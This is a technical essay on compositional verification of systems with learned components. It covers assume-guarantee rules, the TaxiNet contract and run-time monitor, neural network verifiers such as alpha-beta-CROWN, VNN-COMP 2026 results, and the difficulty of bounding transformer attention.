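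One of these cases depends on a setting in the verification tool. A sender passes packets to a buffer with room for eight, and a four-bit counter tracks how many the buffer holds. Because of a bug, the buffer sometimes reports removing a packet when it is empty, and the counter wraps around from 0 to 15. One step later, the sender appears to have broken its guarantee never to overfill the buffer. The engineer assumes that guarantee when checking the buffer, so every run that exposes the bug goes on to violate an assumption. Some tools discard runs that cannot continue without violating an assumption, and therefore report that the faulty buffer is correct.

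*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound And Complete* (Maier, 2003) proves the theoretical limit stated in its title. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues point out that the limit does not apply to rules with extra assumptions that appear only in the premises, such as their own circular rule. For two parts, their rule requires that X satisfies P given A₁, that Y satisfies A₁ given A₂, and that X satisfies A₂ with no assumption, which breaks the circle. So guarantees that look compatible can fail to combine into a guarantee for the whole system, as M2 predicts, but the conditions under which they do combine are known.

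### Does dividing a system save work?

A sound rule is of little practical use if applying it takes more work than checking the whole system at once. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) compared the two approaches in *Breaking up is hard to do*. They call checking the whole system at once "monolithic verification", although the systems themselves had separate parts. For each system and property, they tried every way of dividing the parts into two groups, which gives 31 divisions for a system of six parts. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, with automatically generated assumptions. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of a repeated task and tracked the divisions as the systems grew.

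Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a larger system than monolithic verification could in only a few cases, and in those cases the system was only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke call the results discouraging.

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, a team that includes Cobleigh, give a more favourable account of an earlier version of the study. It covered four properties of a model gas station and nine of Chiron, a graphical user interface. For most of these, they write, learning did better than monolithic verification and produced assumptions with a single state. The two accounts are compatible, because even a large saving in memory makes little difference to the size of system that can be verified when the number of states grows exponentially. If every added customer multiplied the number of states by ten, a method that needed a hundredth of the memory could handle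 only two more customers.

The study considered only divisions into two groups, and its systems grew by repeating one kind of task, so it is weaker evidence about large systems whose parts all differ. It does show that dividing a system doesn't automatically make verification easier. This matters for T1, the premise that the effort of verification grows with the amount an analyst must consider at once, because smaller pieces reduce that amount only if the assumptions between them are also small.

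### Better assumptions and better interfaces

One response to the study was to make the assumptions smaller. In an example from Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, two clients share a resource that a server grants to one of them at a time. Each client can request, receive, be refused or cancel a reservation, which makes eight actions. L* learns an assumption with eight states. But the property that the clients never use the resource together depends only on the four grant and cancellation actions, and three states are enough for an assumption that uses only those.

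Their method, alphabet refinement, looks for such a reduced set automatically. It starts with the interface actions named in the property. If this produces a counterexample that cannot occur in the real system, the method adds actions and tries again.

They tested the method on some of the properties that had given poor results in the earlier study, and on software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for shared resources. The table compares monolithic verification with the method at the largest size of each system, when the method divided the system into its individual modules. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 1 GB of memory.

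| System | Part by part | Whole system at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 5.3 MB, 47 seconds | 6.3 MB, 0.8 seconds |
| Chiron, first property, 5 artists | 7.8 MB, 6.6 seconds | 13.4 MB, 1.2 seconds |
| Chiron, second property, 5 artists | Did not finish | 15.7 MB, 1.5 seconds |
| Mars rover, 6 users | 47 MB, 92 seconds | Ran out of memory |

Alphabet refinement was a great improvement on learning without it, which did not finish in any of the four cases. Compared with monolithic verification, working part by part used less memory in three cases but was much slower in two of them. A different assume-guarantee rule did finish the second Chiron property, in 58 seconds. The rover is the clear success, but monolithic verification had already worked with five users, so the gain was only one system size. These results fit the pattern Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke had found.

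More recently, Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, infer an invariant for each component so that the invariants together prove the whole system safe. In two case studies, they found evidence that this was more efficient than searching for a single global invariant. They also report that the component invariants gave insight into individual parts of the specification that a global one did not.

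Another response is to have people choose where to divide the system. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) found that assume-guarantee reasoning did not instantly solve large verification problems, and that its success depended critically on building suitable abstraction modules, which are simplified stand-ins for parts of the system.

Hardware engineers have an advantage here because they design the interfaces themselves. Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, who worked at Oski Technology, NVIDIA and Ikanos, report that many chip projects require model checking before a design is approved. A whole chip is too large to model check, so engineers check smaller units, each usually the work of one designer, and replace the neighbouring units with assumptions about the signals they send. A well-designed interface probably follows fairly simple contracts, even if nobody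 has written them down, and trying to verify it can reveal them.

Chip designers therefore work under very different conditions from those in the 2008 study, which tried every possible cut, most of which no engineer would have chosen. Their experience suggests that modularity helps verification when the parts exchange little information and were designed to follow a simple rule for exchanging it. An arbitrary boundary inside a trained network meets neither condition, and neither do the boundaries between its layers.

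### Contracts for a network that sees

A camera network makes the check on Y much harder because it has no specification and takes images as input. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposes building the network's contract out of many small regions. In the paper's example, a car must stop within three seconds if the traffic light ahead is red. Under the contract for the brakes and the vehicle, the car stops within three seconds whenever the network reports a red light. The network's contract must then link that report to the image.

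To get that contract, an algorithm groups training images that lie close together and have the same label. Each group defines a region around a central input, and a verifier tries to prove that the network is locally robust throughout that region. The regions where the proof succeeds make up the network's contract. For some regions, the verifier may only be able to prove a weaker guarantee, that the network never gives one particular wrong label. This can still be useful in a car, where it might be acceptable for the network to sometimes mistake a green traffic light for yellow, as long as it never mistakes red for green.

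The proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid collisions; the traffic light is only an illustration. One proposed version of ACAS Xu uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known correct answers, the researchers proved 177 input regions safe. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it avoids particular wrong answers.

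These guarantees apply only inside the regions, so the system needs a run-time guard that detects any other input and takes a fail-safe action. ACAS Xu is a favourable case, because its five inputs are physical quantities and experts could say which advice was correct. With camera images, such regions would leave out most photographs of red lights. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu acknowledge that researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for learned components.

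### Deriving the contract from the rest of the system

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analyse the conventional parts of a system without the network and calculate what any network would have to do to keep the system safe. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommended a similar approach, working back from the behaviour of the whole car to the requirements on its vision.

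The case study is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. A controller uses the estimates to steer left, steer right or go straight. An industrial partner supplied two safety properties: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

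The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite-state machine, which corresponds to X, by dividing the possible distances and headings into intervals. They first confirmed that the system is safe if the estimates are always right. Then they let the estimates take any value and computed the weakest assumption that rules out every violation. The method adapts one that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer had developed for ordinary software. It marks the states that violate a property, works backwards to find the states from which no later estimate can prevent a violation, and forbids the estimates that lead to those states.

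The resulting assumption describes all the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe, whatever network produces them. It is also small. With three intervals for distance, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 intervals, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and computing it took 82 seconds on a MacBook Air. (These figures are for an assumption about the estimates alone.)

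If the assumption may also refer to the aircraft's true position, it yields requirements for individual images. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing more than about 12 degrees further right. With the coarsest intervals, the network can give nine different estimates. Three are acceptable because they make the controller turn left, as safety requires, although only one of them is correct. A contract for perception can therefore permit harmless errors. It also needs no formula to pick out the relevant images, because it refers to where the aircraft was when the camera took the picture.

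The remaining check, on Y, requires proving that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues judge this infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody has an adequate mathematical model of the camera or of changes in light and weather. They instead propose a run-time monitor that follows the sequence of estimates and aborts the operation as soon as the sequence violates the assumption. The aircraft's true position is not available to the monitor, so it has to use a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to estimates. For some systems, no assumption of this kind would be enough to ensure safety.

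The researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and built a probabilistic model of the whole system to find out how often the monitor would intervene. In the published version of the model, the network puts the aircraft in the correct distance interval 96% of the time when it is near the centre line, but only 32% of the time when it is far to the left. Model checking showed that the monitored system never violates either safety property, and that the probability of a violated assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

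The proof therefore covers the controller, aircraft and monitor together, whatever network is used, provided that the models of the aircraft and controller are accurate. The drawback is that the aircraft will eventually abort. On a taxiway it can probably stop, but the same solution would be much less attractive for an aircraft in flight, which can't stop.

### When guarantees add up

The TaxiNet contract concerns two numbers, but a car in city traffic has to recognise many kinds of object, so its contracts would need to cover much more. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, set out what such a contract should contain. A network that reports a pedestrian should also report its evidence, where and for how long the report is valid, how uncertain it is, and under what conditions it can be relied on. Both sides of the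 interface need the same units, coordinates and list of object types, and a way to report that something is unknown. Because learned parts make errors at random, a contract may have to state probabilities or sets of possible values instead of yes or no.

They also warn about the step that converts a network's output into the objects and relations a planner uses. A mistake there can produce correctly formatted data with the wrong meaning, so every later proof would rest on a false description of the scene. They want engineers to verify these conversions separately.

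The paper is a research agenda, so it shows more about what specialists think is missing than about what they can already do. It states that contracts of this kind document what a component should do but do not by themselves guarantee that the component does it. It still argues for contracts because the alternative, building and verifying a faithful model of a complete system with learned parts, is generally intractable. Contracts could also make updates easier, since engineers may not need to verify the whole system again if a new version of a network meets the same contracts as the old one.

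M2 is therefore false as a general claim. Guarantees for the parts combine into a guarantee for the whole when each part has a contract, someone has checked the part against it, and any circular dependencies run from earlier steps to later ones. Chip designers rely on this in practice. M2 does hold for parts that have no contract. It holds in a weaker form when nobody can check a part's contract, because the guarantee for the whole still depends on an unproved assumption. This is the case for TaxiNet unless the monitor enforces the assumption.

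Contracts also weaken M1, the premise that each kind of part needs its own method. As Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu note, engineers can use one tool for a controller's software and another for the physics of the vehicle, as long as the contracts can express both tools' results. Different kinds of parts still need different methods, but no single method has to verify a property across all of them.

An end-to-end network would have the same unsolved problem as TaxiNet. An analyst could work out which steering commands are safe in each position, but proving that the network always gives one of them would again require a model of the camera and the weather. The mixed design does give engineers an additional place to look for errors, since they can compare TaxiNet's estimates with the aircraft's measured position. They can also change the controller and recompute the assumption without retraining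 the network.

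## How neural network verifiers work and what limits them

A contract for a neural network helps only if somebody can check that the network satisfies it. Nobody could do this for TaxiNet, because the contract was about the aircraft's position and the network receives images. If a contract describes the network's own inputs, such as a range of values for each pixel, a neural network verifier can attempt the check. Researchers run these verifiers on networks of very different sizes, so the results also test T1, the premise that verification takes more effort when an analyst must handle more at once.

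*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) expresses a verifier's search for a counterexample as a set of constraints. Each ReLU unit contributes one equation, setting its output to max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. The verifier then adds Φ, the condition on the input, and the negation of Ψ, the condition on the output. If some assignment of numbers satisfies all the constraints, its input values are a counterexample. If no assignment does, the property holds for every input that satisfies Φ.

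### Why verification is NP-complete

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) notes that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, since it only requires running the network on it. But finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose answers are quick to check, because all of those problems can be rewritten as questions about ReLU networks. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve all of them quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

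Such a translation usually starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "p or not-q or r". The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, included networks that encode such problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a problem with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLU units, and two outputs.

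In one arrangement of that size, each input represents a variable as a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The clause "p or not-q or r" fails only when q is true and the other two are false, so the unit ReLU(q − p − r) equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so it is 1 if every clause holds and at most 0 otherwise. This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, so two more units per variable compute ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output y₂ is the sum of these values. The specification is that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A counterexample is therefore a solution to the puzzle, and a proof of the specification shows that the puzzle has no solution.

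Uniformity does not remove the worst case, which can occur even in a single layer of identical units, about as uniform as a network can be. But the worst case is a poor guide to how hard ordinary cases are. Four of the tools in the competition settled all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each.

### Bound propagation

Each unit in the network is either on (passing a positive number) or off, and checking every combination would take far too long in most networks. Verifiers therefore start with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the network's values, layer by layer, for the inputs in question. If the limits on the output already imply Ψ, the proof is finished.

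Take a network with one input x between −2 and 2, two ReLU units and one output:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1), y = a − 2b.

Suppose the specification says that y never exceeds 1.2. This is true because y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 by x = 2.

The simplest form of bound propagation gives each unit a range. Here a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1. The largest y these ranges allow is 2 − 0 = 2, so the proof fails. But a reaches 2 only when x is 2, and then b is 1. The ranges don't record that both units depend on the same input.

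Linear bound propagation keeps some of this information by bounding each unit with a straight line in x. Over the range from −2 to 2, the graph of ReLU(x) lies below the line that joins its two ends, which gives

a ≤ (x + 2)/2.

From below, any line through the corner of the graph will do if its slope s is between 0 and 1:

b ≥ s(x − 1).

Putting both into the formula for y gives

y ≤ (x + 2)/2 − 2s(x − 1).

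With s = 0 the right-hand side still reaches 2. With s = ¼ the x cancels and the limit is 1.5, the best that lines of this kind can achieve. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, searches for good slopes automatically, with much the same method developers use to train networks. Even the best slope gives a limit above 1.2, so bound propagation alone can only return "unknown".

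### Branch and bound

The verifier now splits the problem into two cases, according to whether b is on or off.

- If b is on, x is at least 1. Then a is on too, so a = x, b = x − 1 and y = 2 − x, which is at most 1.
- If b is off, x is at most 1. Then b = 0 and a is at most 1, so y is at most 1.

Both cases satisfy the specification, and together they cover every input. One split was enough, even though the two units have up to four on-off combinations.

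In a larger network, the verifier repeats this in a procedure called branch and bound. It keeps a list of open cases and computes bounds for each. It crosses off the cases where the bounds prove the property and splits the rest, either on another uncertain unit or by halving an input's range. Most tools also search for counterexamples, since a single one disproves the property. The method is sound as long as every bound is valid. It is complete for ReLU networks, given enough time, because once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the verifier can compute the exact answer.

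In the example, the condition "b is on" translated directly into a range for x, but a unit deep in a network depends on the input in a much more complicated way. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to a technique for building such conditions into the bounds.

The amount of computation depends mainly on how early the verifier can settle cases. If sixty units are uncertain and the bounds settle a case after ten splits, the verifier avoids up to 2^50 combinations of the other fifty. If the bounds are loose, it has to keep splitting. Units whose sign is already certain need no splitting, and a network may have millions of them. *Clip-and-Verify* uses the linear bounds to remove parts of a case already proven safe, which tightens the bounds on what remains. In some instances this reduced the number of cases by 96%.

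### One tool for many architectures

Bound propagation handles one operation at a time. For each type of operation, such as a ReLU or a convolution, the tool needs a rule that turns limits on the inputs into valid limits on the outputs. It can then apply the rules in whatever order the network requires, because the output limits of one operation become the input limits of the next. According to Ladner and colleagues, the library behind alpha-beta-CROWN has rules for convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, among others, and accepts general arrangements of their operations. PyRAT, a French verifier, covers a similar range.

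At least inside a network, this weakens M1, the premise that each kind of part needs its own method. A new kind of part needs a new rule, but not a separate rule for every combination with the existing parts. Uniformity still has some practical value, because more tools support the common operations. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, currently handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, and entered 11 benchmarks. Another newcomer, Agate, could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input.

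Uniformity saves the programmer much more work than it saves the computer. A verifier needs only one set of rules for a network with fifty layers of the same type, but it still has to compute bounds for all fifty because each layer has its own weights.

A sound rule can still give limits too wide to prove anything. The approach suits networks that pass data through a fixed sequence of numerical operations. A planner that keeps searching until it finds a path does not fit this pattern, so M1 has more force for systems that contain ordinary code.

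### What verifiers can do in 2026

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same networks and specifications, and runs the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for "unknown" or running out of time. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

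The networks ranged from small controllers to image generators, object detectors and two small vision transformers. Some included other components, such as a model of the system the network controls. The main track had 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

That percentage depends heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled all of those instances. It settled 91% of the rest. Some benchmarks are also harder than a random sample would be, because their designers removed the images that simple bounds could verify.

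| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 (image classification) | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

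The smallest networks in the table were easy, but so was the largest. The reason is what the specifications asked.

When researchers first verified ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a time limit of 116 seconds, and alpha-beta-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. Verifiers need splitting even for networks this small. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses bound propagation without splitting, proved 54 instances, while the best tools proved 139.

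VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Its 18 properties concern local robustness and allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all of them, taking between 9 and 26 seconds for each of fifteen and about 18 minutes for each of the other three. The slow ones are probably those that allow the most pixels to change. Changing one pixel has little effect on most of the sums inside the network, so nearly every unit stays on or stays off, and the verifier has few units to split into cases.

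These proofs therefore do not show that anyone can verify a 138-million-parameter network in general. A proof about one pixel in one photograph covers a tiny fraction of the network's possible inputs. An ACAS Xu property covers ranges of distances, angles and speeds, which is much closer to what an engineer needs to know.

#### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck finished a very close second, settling 3,108 instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the tool in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They entered it in every benchmark, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

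This matters for M1 because much of the work of supporting a new kind of part has been writing the software. If an AI can produce a competitive verifier in two months, adding rules for a new operation should take little effort. But Vibecheck drew on methods that researchers had spent years developing, including the slope optimisation in the example above, so it is weaker evidence that AI makes it easy to find a tight bound for an operation that nobody has studied.

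A clean record in the competition also doesn't prove that a verifier is sound. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree about whether a property holds, the one reporting that it fails must produce a counterexample. A tool that wrongly reports "holds" therefore goes unpenalised if no rival finds one. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using problems with known answers, including the 3-SAT puzzles and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Alpha-beta-CROWN's only penalty came from the hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 penalties in the main track.

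Rounding also causes disputes. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both would count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise tools that had proved the property. They hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

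### Same architecture, different cost

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size and specification. Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still differ in difficulty. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes a network and produces an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to prove. It does this by taking units whose sign was certain and making their sign uncertain.

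A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose a unit receives a value z that always lies between 2 and 4. The unit is always on, so a verifier never has to split on it. But for these values z is also equal to

3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z).

A network that computes z this way gives the same output but has two uncertain units. Repeating this change throughout a network adds many more. The 2026 benchmark mixed original networks with altered ones. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, but PyRAT settled 94 and Bright 82, so how much the alterations hinder verification also depends on the verifier.

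Some architectures make verification easier. A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions of its input, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minimums. To prove that the output never exceeds some number k, a verifier can check each group separately for an input that makes every function in the group greater than k. Each check is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. A network with 64 groups needs 64 linear programs, whatever its weights are.

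The lattice design helps because each part has a fixed role, such as taking a minimum, whereas the function of an ordinary ReLU layer depends on its weights. Every ReLU network has an equivalent lattice network, but the lattice version may be exponentially larger, so conversion is not a general solution. General-purpose tools also did well on the competition's lattice networks, which had up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero. Four of the top tools settled all 32 instances. But these networks have only two inputs, which makes the input range easy to divide.

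Training also affects how long verification takes. In another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used certified training on six image classifiers, in three pairs of one standard-width and one wider network. Certified training includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective so that the network learns weights for which those bounds are tight. He ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each network, allowing 1,000 seconds per property. The table shows how often the verifier ran out of time. The radius is the largest change allowed to each pixel's brightness, on a scale of 255 steps.

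| Images and radius | Standard network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Widening the network more than doubled the share of timeouts at a radius of two steps but made no difference at eight. Timeouts also fell at the larger radius, although a larger radius normally makes verification harder because more units become uncertain. This is probably because Kaulen trained each network for its own radius, and training for a large radius pushes the weights much further towards ones that are easy to bound.

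The verifier timed out less often on the standard network for eight steps than on the one for two steps, but the eight-step network was less accurate. It classified only 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.5% for the two-step network. Fewer timeouts also did not mean more guarantees. The verifier certified 35.5% of images for the eight-step network and 66.0% for the two-step network, because it more often found that the eight-step network had failed.

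### Dividing one network into pieces

Verifiers can run out of memory as well as time. Duong and colleagues tested alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT on residual networks, a common type of image classifier, with increasing numbers of similar blocks. Both verifiers could handle up to nine blocks before running out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, has 16 blocks.

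Their tool, CoVeNN, gets around this with assume-guarantee reasoning. It cuts the network into consecutive pieces and runs an existing verifier on one piece at a time. Data flows in only one direction, so the circular reasoning that misleads chip engineers cannot arise. The assumption between two pieces is an upper and a lower limit for each number that crosses the cut. The verifier must show that the first piece's outputs stay within these limits for every input that satisfies Φ, and that the second piece's outputs satisfy Ψ for all values within them. CoVeNN prioritizes cuts between layers, at points where few numbers cross.

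The limits are hard to choose because the second proof fails if they are too wide and the first fails if they are too narrow. Duong and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network in which two numbers pass from the first piece to the second. Ordinary bound propagation places the first number between −5 and 5 and the second between −10 and 10, which is too loose to prove the property. CoVeNN then runs the first piece on sample inputs and finds values only from −2 to 2 and from −4 to 4. It tries limits between the sampled and propagated ranges, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5, but cannot prove them.

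When the attempt fails, the verifier reports how far each limit falls short of what it can prove. CoVeNN widens the limits by that amount, giving ranges of −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. These ranges hold for the first piece and are tight enough for the second piece to satisfy the specification. If they weren't, CoVeNN could try again, up to a set number of rounds.

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks and 140 properties, and it proved nearly seven times as many properties as existing verifiers. The advantage is probably greatest for networks that exceed the other tools' memory. CoVeNN takes extra time, and it is incomplete because separate limits for each number discard any relationship between the numbers, as the ranges for a and b did in the two-unit example. It also returns only "holds" or "unknown", so finding counterexamples requires other tools.

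The result is more favourable to dividing a system than Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke's study of concurrent programs was. CoVeNN's assumptions stay small, with only two limits for each number, and dividing the network reduces the use of memory, which is what the other verifiers run out of. The result also qualifies T2, the premise that a trained network has no interface with a stated duty where it could be divided. Nobody had to state a duty for either piece, because CoVeNN worked out a contract by itself. But that contract holds only for the inputs in one specification, often the neighbourhood of a single image, and CoVeNN has to compute a new one for the next. An engineer cannot reuse it the way a car's designer can reuse a contract for the brakes.

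T1 is right that size matters. Bigger networks need more memory, and widening a network can double the number of proofs that run out of time. But the number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. A verifier mostly has to deal with all the units that the specification leaves uncertain at once, and which units those are depends on the weights and on how wide a range of inputs the specification covers. A large network may therefore be easy to verify for a narrow property, while a layer of a few hundred units can encode a hard puzzle. Developers can make a network easier to verify without shrinking it by training it so that fewer units are uncertain, though Kaulen's results suggest that this can reduce accuracy considerably.

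## Why transformers are hard for neural network verifiers

Verifiers do best on networks made mostly of weighted sums and ReLUs. A transformer's layers all have the same structure, but besides computing many weighted sums, each layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, takes exponentials, and divides.

Most of the difficulty comes from attention. An attention head computes three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score that token i gives to token j is

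sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).

The head's output for token i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Every layer runs several heads in parallel.

### Multiplying two varying numbers

An ordinary feed-forward network multiplies varying numbers only by fixed weights, so a verifier's linear bounds stay linear through those multiplications. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and then attention weights by values, and all of these change with the input.

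Take one entry q of a query and one entry k of a key, each between −1 and 1. A standard linear upper bound on their product is

qk ≤ q − k + 1,

which is valid because (1 + q)(1 − k) is never negative. At q = k = 0 the bound gives 1, although the true product is 0. No other linear bound does better at that point. The product is 1 at q = k = 1 and again at q = k = −1, so any linear bound must be at least 1 in both places, and halfway between them it takes the average of the two values.

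This slack is most harmful when q and k depend on the same input. If q = x and k = −x, the product is −x², which never exceeds 0, but a verifier that bounds the product without accounting for how q and k were computed can't prove an upper bound below 1.

Splitting into cases also helps less than it does with ReLUs, which become exactly linear once fixed as on or off. If a verifier halves the range of q to between 0 and 1, the slack at the centre of the new range falls from 1 to ½, but the product stays curved after any number of splits. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN can split on such operations, but the argument that branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks no longer applies.

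### Softmax, normalization and growing slack

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that softmax is fairly tractable, although it looks like the worst of these operations. If each score can vary independently within a known range and the values are fixed, a program can find the largest possible output by sorting the values and raising the scores of the highest ones. A verifier can still lose information at this step if it limits each weight separately. With two tokens whose scores each lie between −1 and 1, either weight can be as high as 0.88, so separate limits would allow both to be 0.88 at once, even though the weights must add up to 1.

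Layer normalization, the rescaling step in each layer, subtracts the average of a token's vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, which depends on all the entries. If a vector of d entries can move by a distance of at most ρ in any direction, the squares of the changes can add at most ρ²/d to the variance. A method that bounds each entry separately gives a limit d − 1 times as large, because it allows every entry to move by almost the full distance at once. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model whose vectors have 768 entries, that limit is 767 times too large.

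Loose bounds in one layer make the next layer's bounds looser. If q and k each vary by r on either side of zero, the gap between the bound on their product and its true value is r² in the middle of their range. Ranges for q and k that are twice as wide as necessary therefore quadruple this gap. The exponential in softmax can magnify the error further: if the upper bound on a score s is too high by 2, the bound on exp(s) is too high by a factor of about 7.4. The error then enters the residual stream, from which the next layer computes its queries and keys.

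Ataei measured this effect in GPT-2 small by perturbing one token, passing it through one layer and following the change to a head in the next. For the curved part of the change, which a linear approximation misses, his theory predicted that bounding one operation at a time would overestimate the maximum by a median factor of 140. CROWN, the bound propagation method on which alpha-beta-CROWN builds, was looser by a further factor of up to 2.3 at the smaller perturbations. These bounds are loose because they add up each operation's worst case, although no single input produces all the worst cases together, and choosing better slopes for the linear bounds cannot remove this loss.

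M1, the premise that each kind of part needs its own method, therefore applies more strongly inside a transformer than the range of networks that verifiers accept would suggest. A verifier can be sound with a separate rule for each operation, but to get tight bounds it needs a method that treats several different operations jointly. Such methods are harder to design and slower to run.

### How hard a single head can be

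Ataei also proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard for a single attention head that reads only two tokens, if the entries of both tokens vary within fixed ranges and one of the tokens supplies the query. The proof uses the product of query and key to encode max-cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Once the score can vary by between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the worst case to within 0.5% of the output's range, unless P = NP.

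The problem is much easier if the query is fixed, because each score then depends on only one varying token. In that case, Ataei's method finds the exact worst case for a head of GPT-2 small in a median of 0.13 seconds. The problem is also easy if each token comes from a list, such as the synonyms of a word. Twenty words with five candidates each make about 95 trillion sentences, but the method needs to compute only about 500 scores to find the worst one for a given head.

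Both shortcuts apply to a single head. From the second layer on, each token's vector contains information from other tokens, so a word with five synonyms no longer has just five possible vectors. A query that was fixed in the first layer may also vary.

### What the methods of 2026 can handle

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bound on the product of q and k. An earlier verifier, CrownBaF, always used the plane q − k + 1. The plane k − q + 1 is equally valid, and the lower of the two is the better limit at any given point. But the lower of two planes isn't itself a plane, and carrying both through every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues write the lower one as

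(q − k + 1) − ReLU(2(q − k)),

and then use the standard trick of replacing the ReLU with a straight line of slope α, between 0 and 1. The result is

qk ≤ 1 + (1 − 2α)(q − k).

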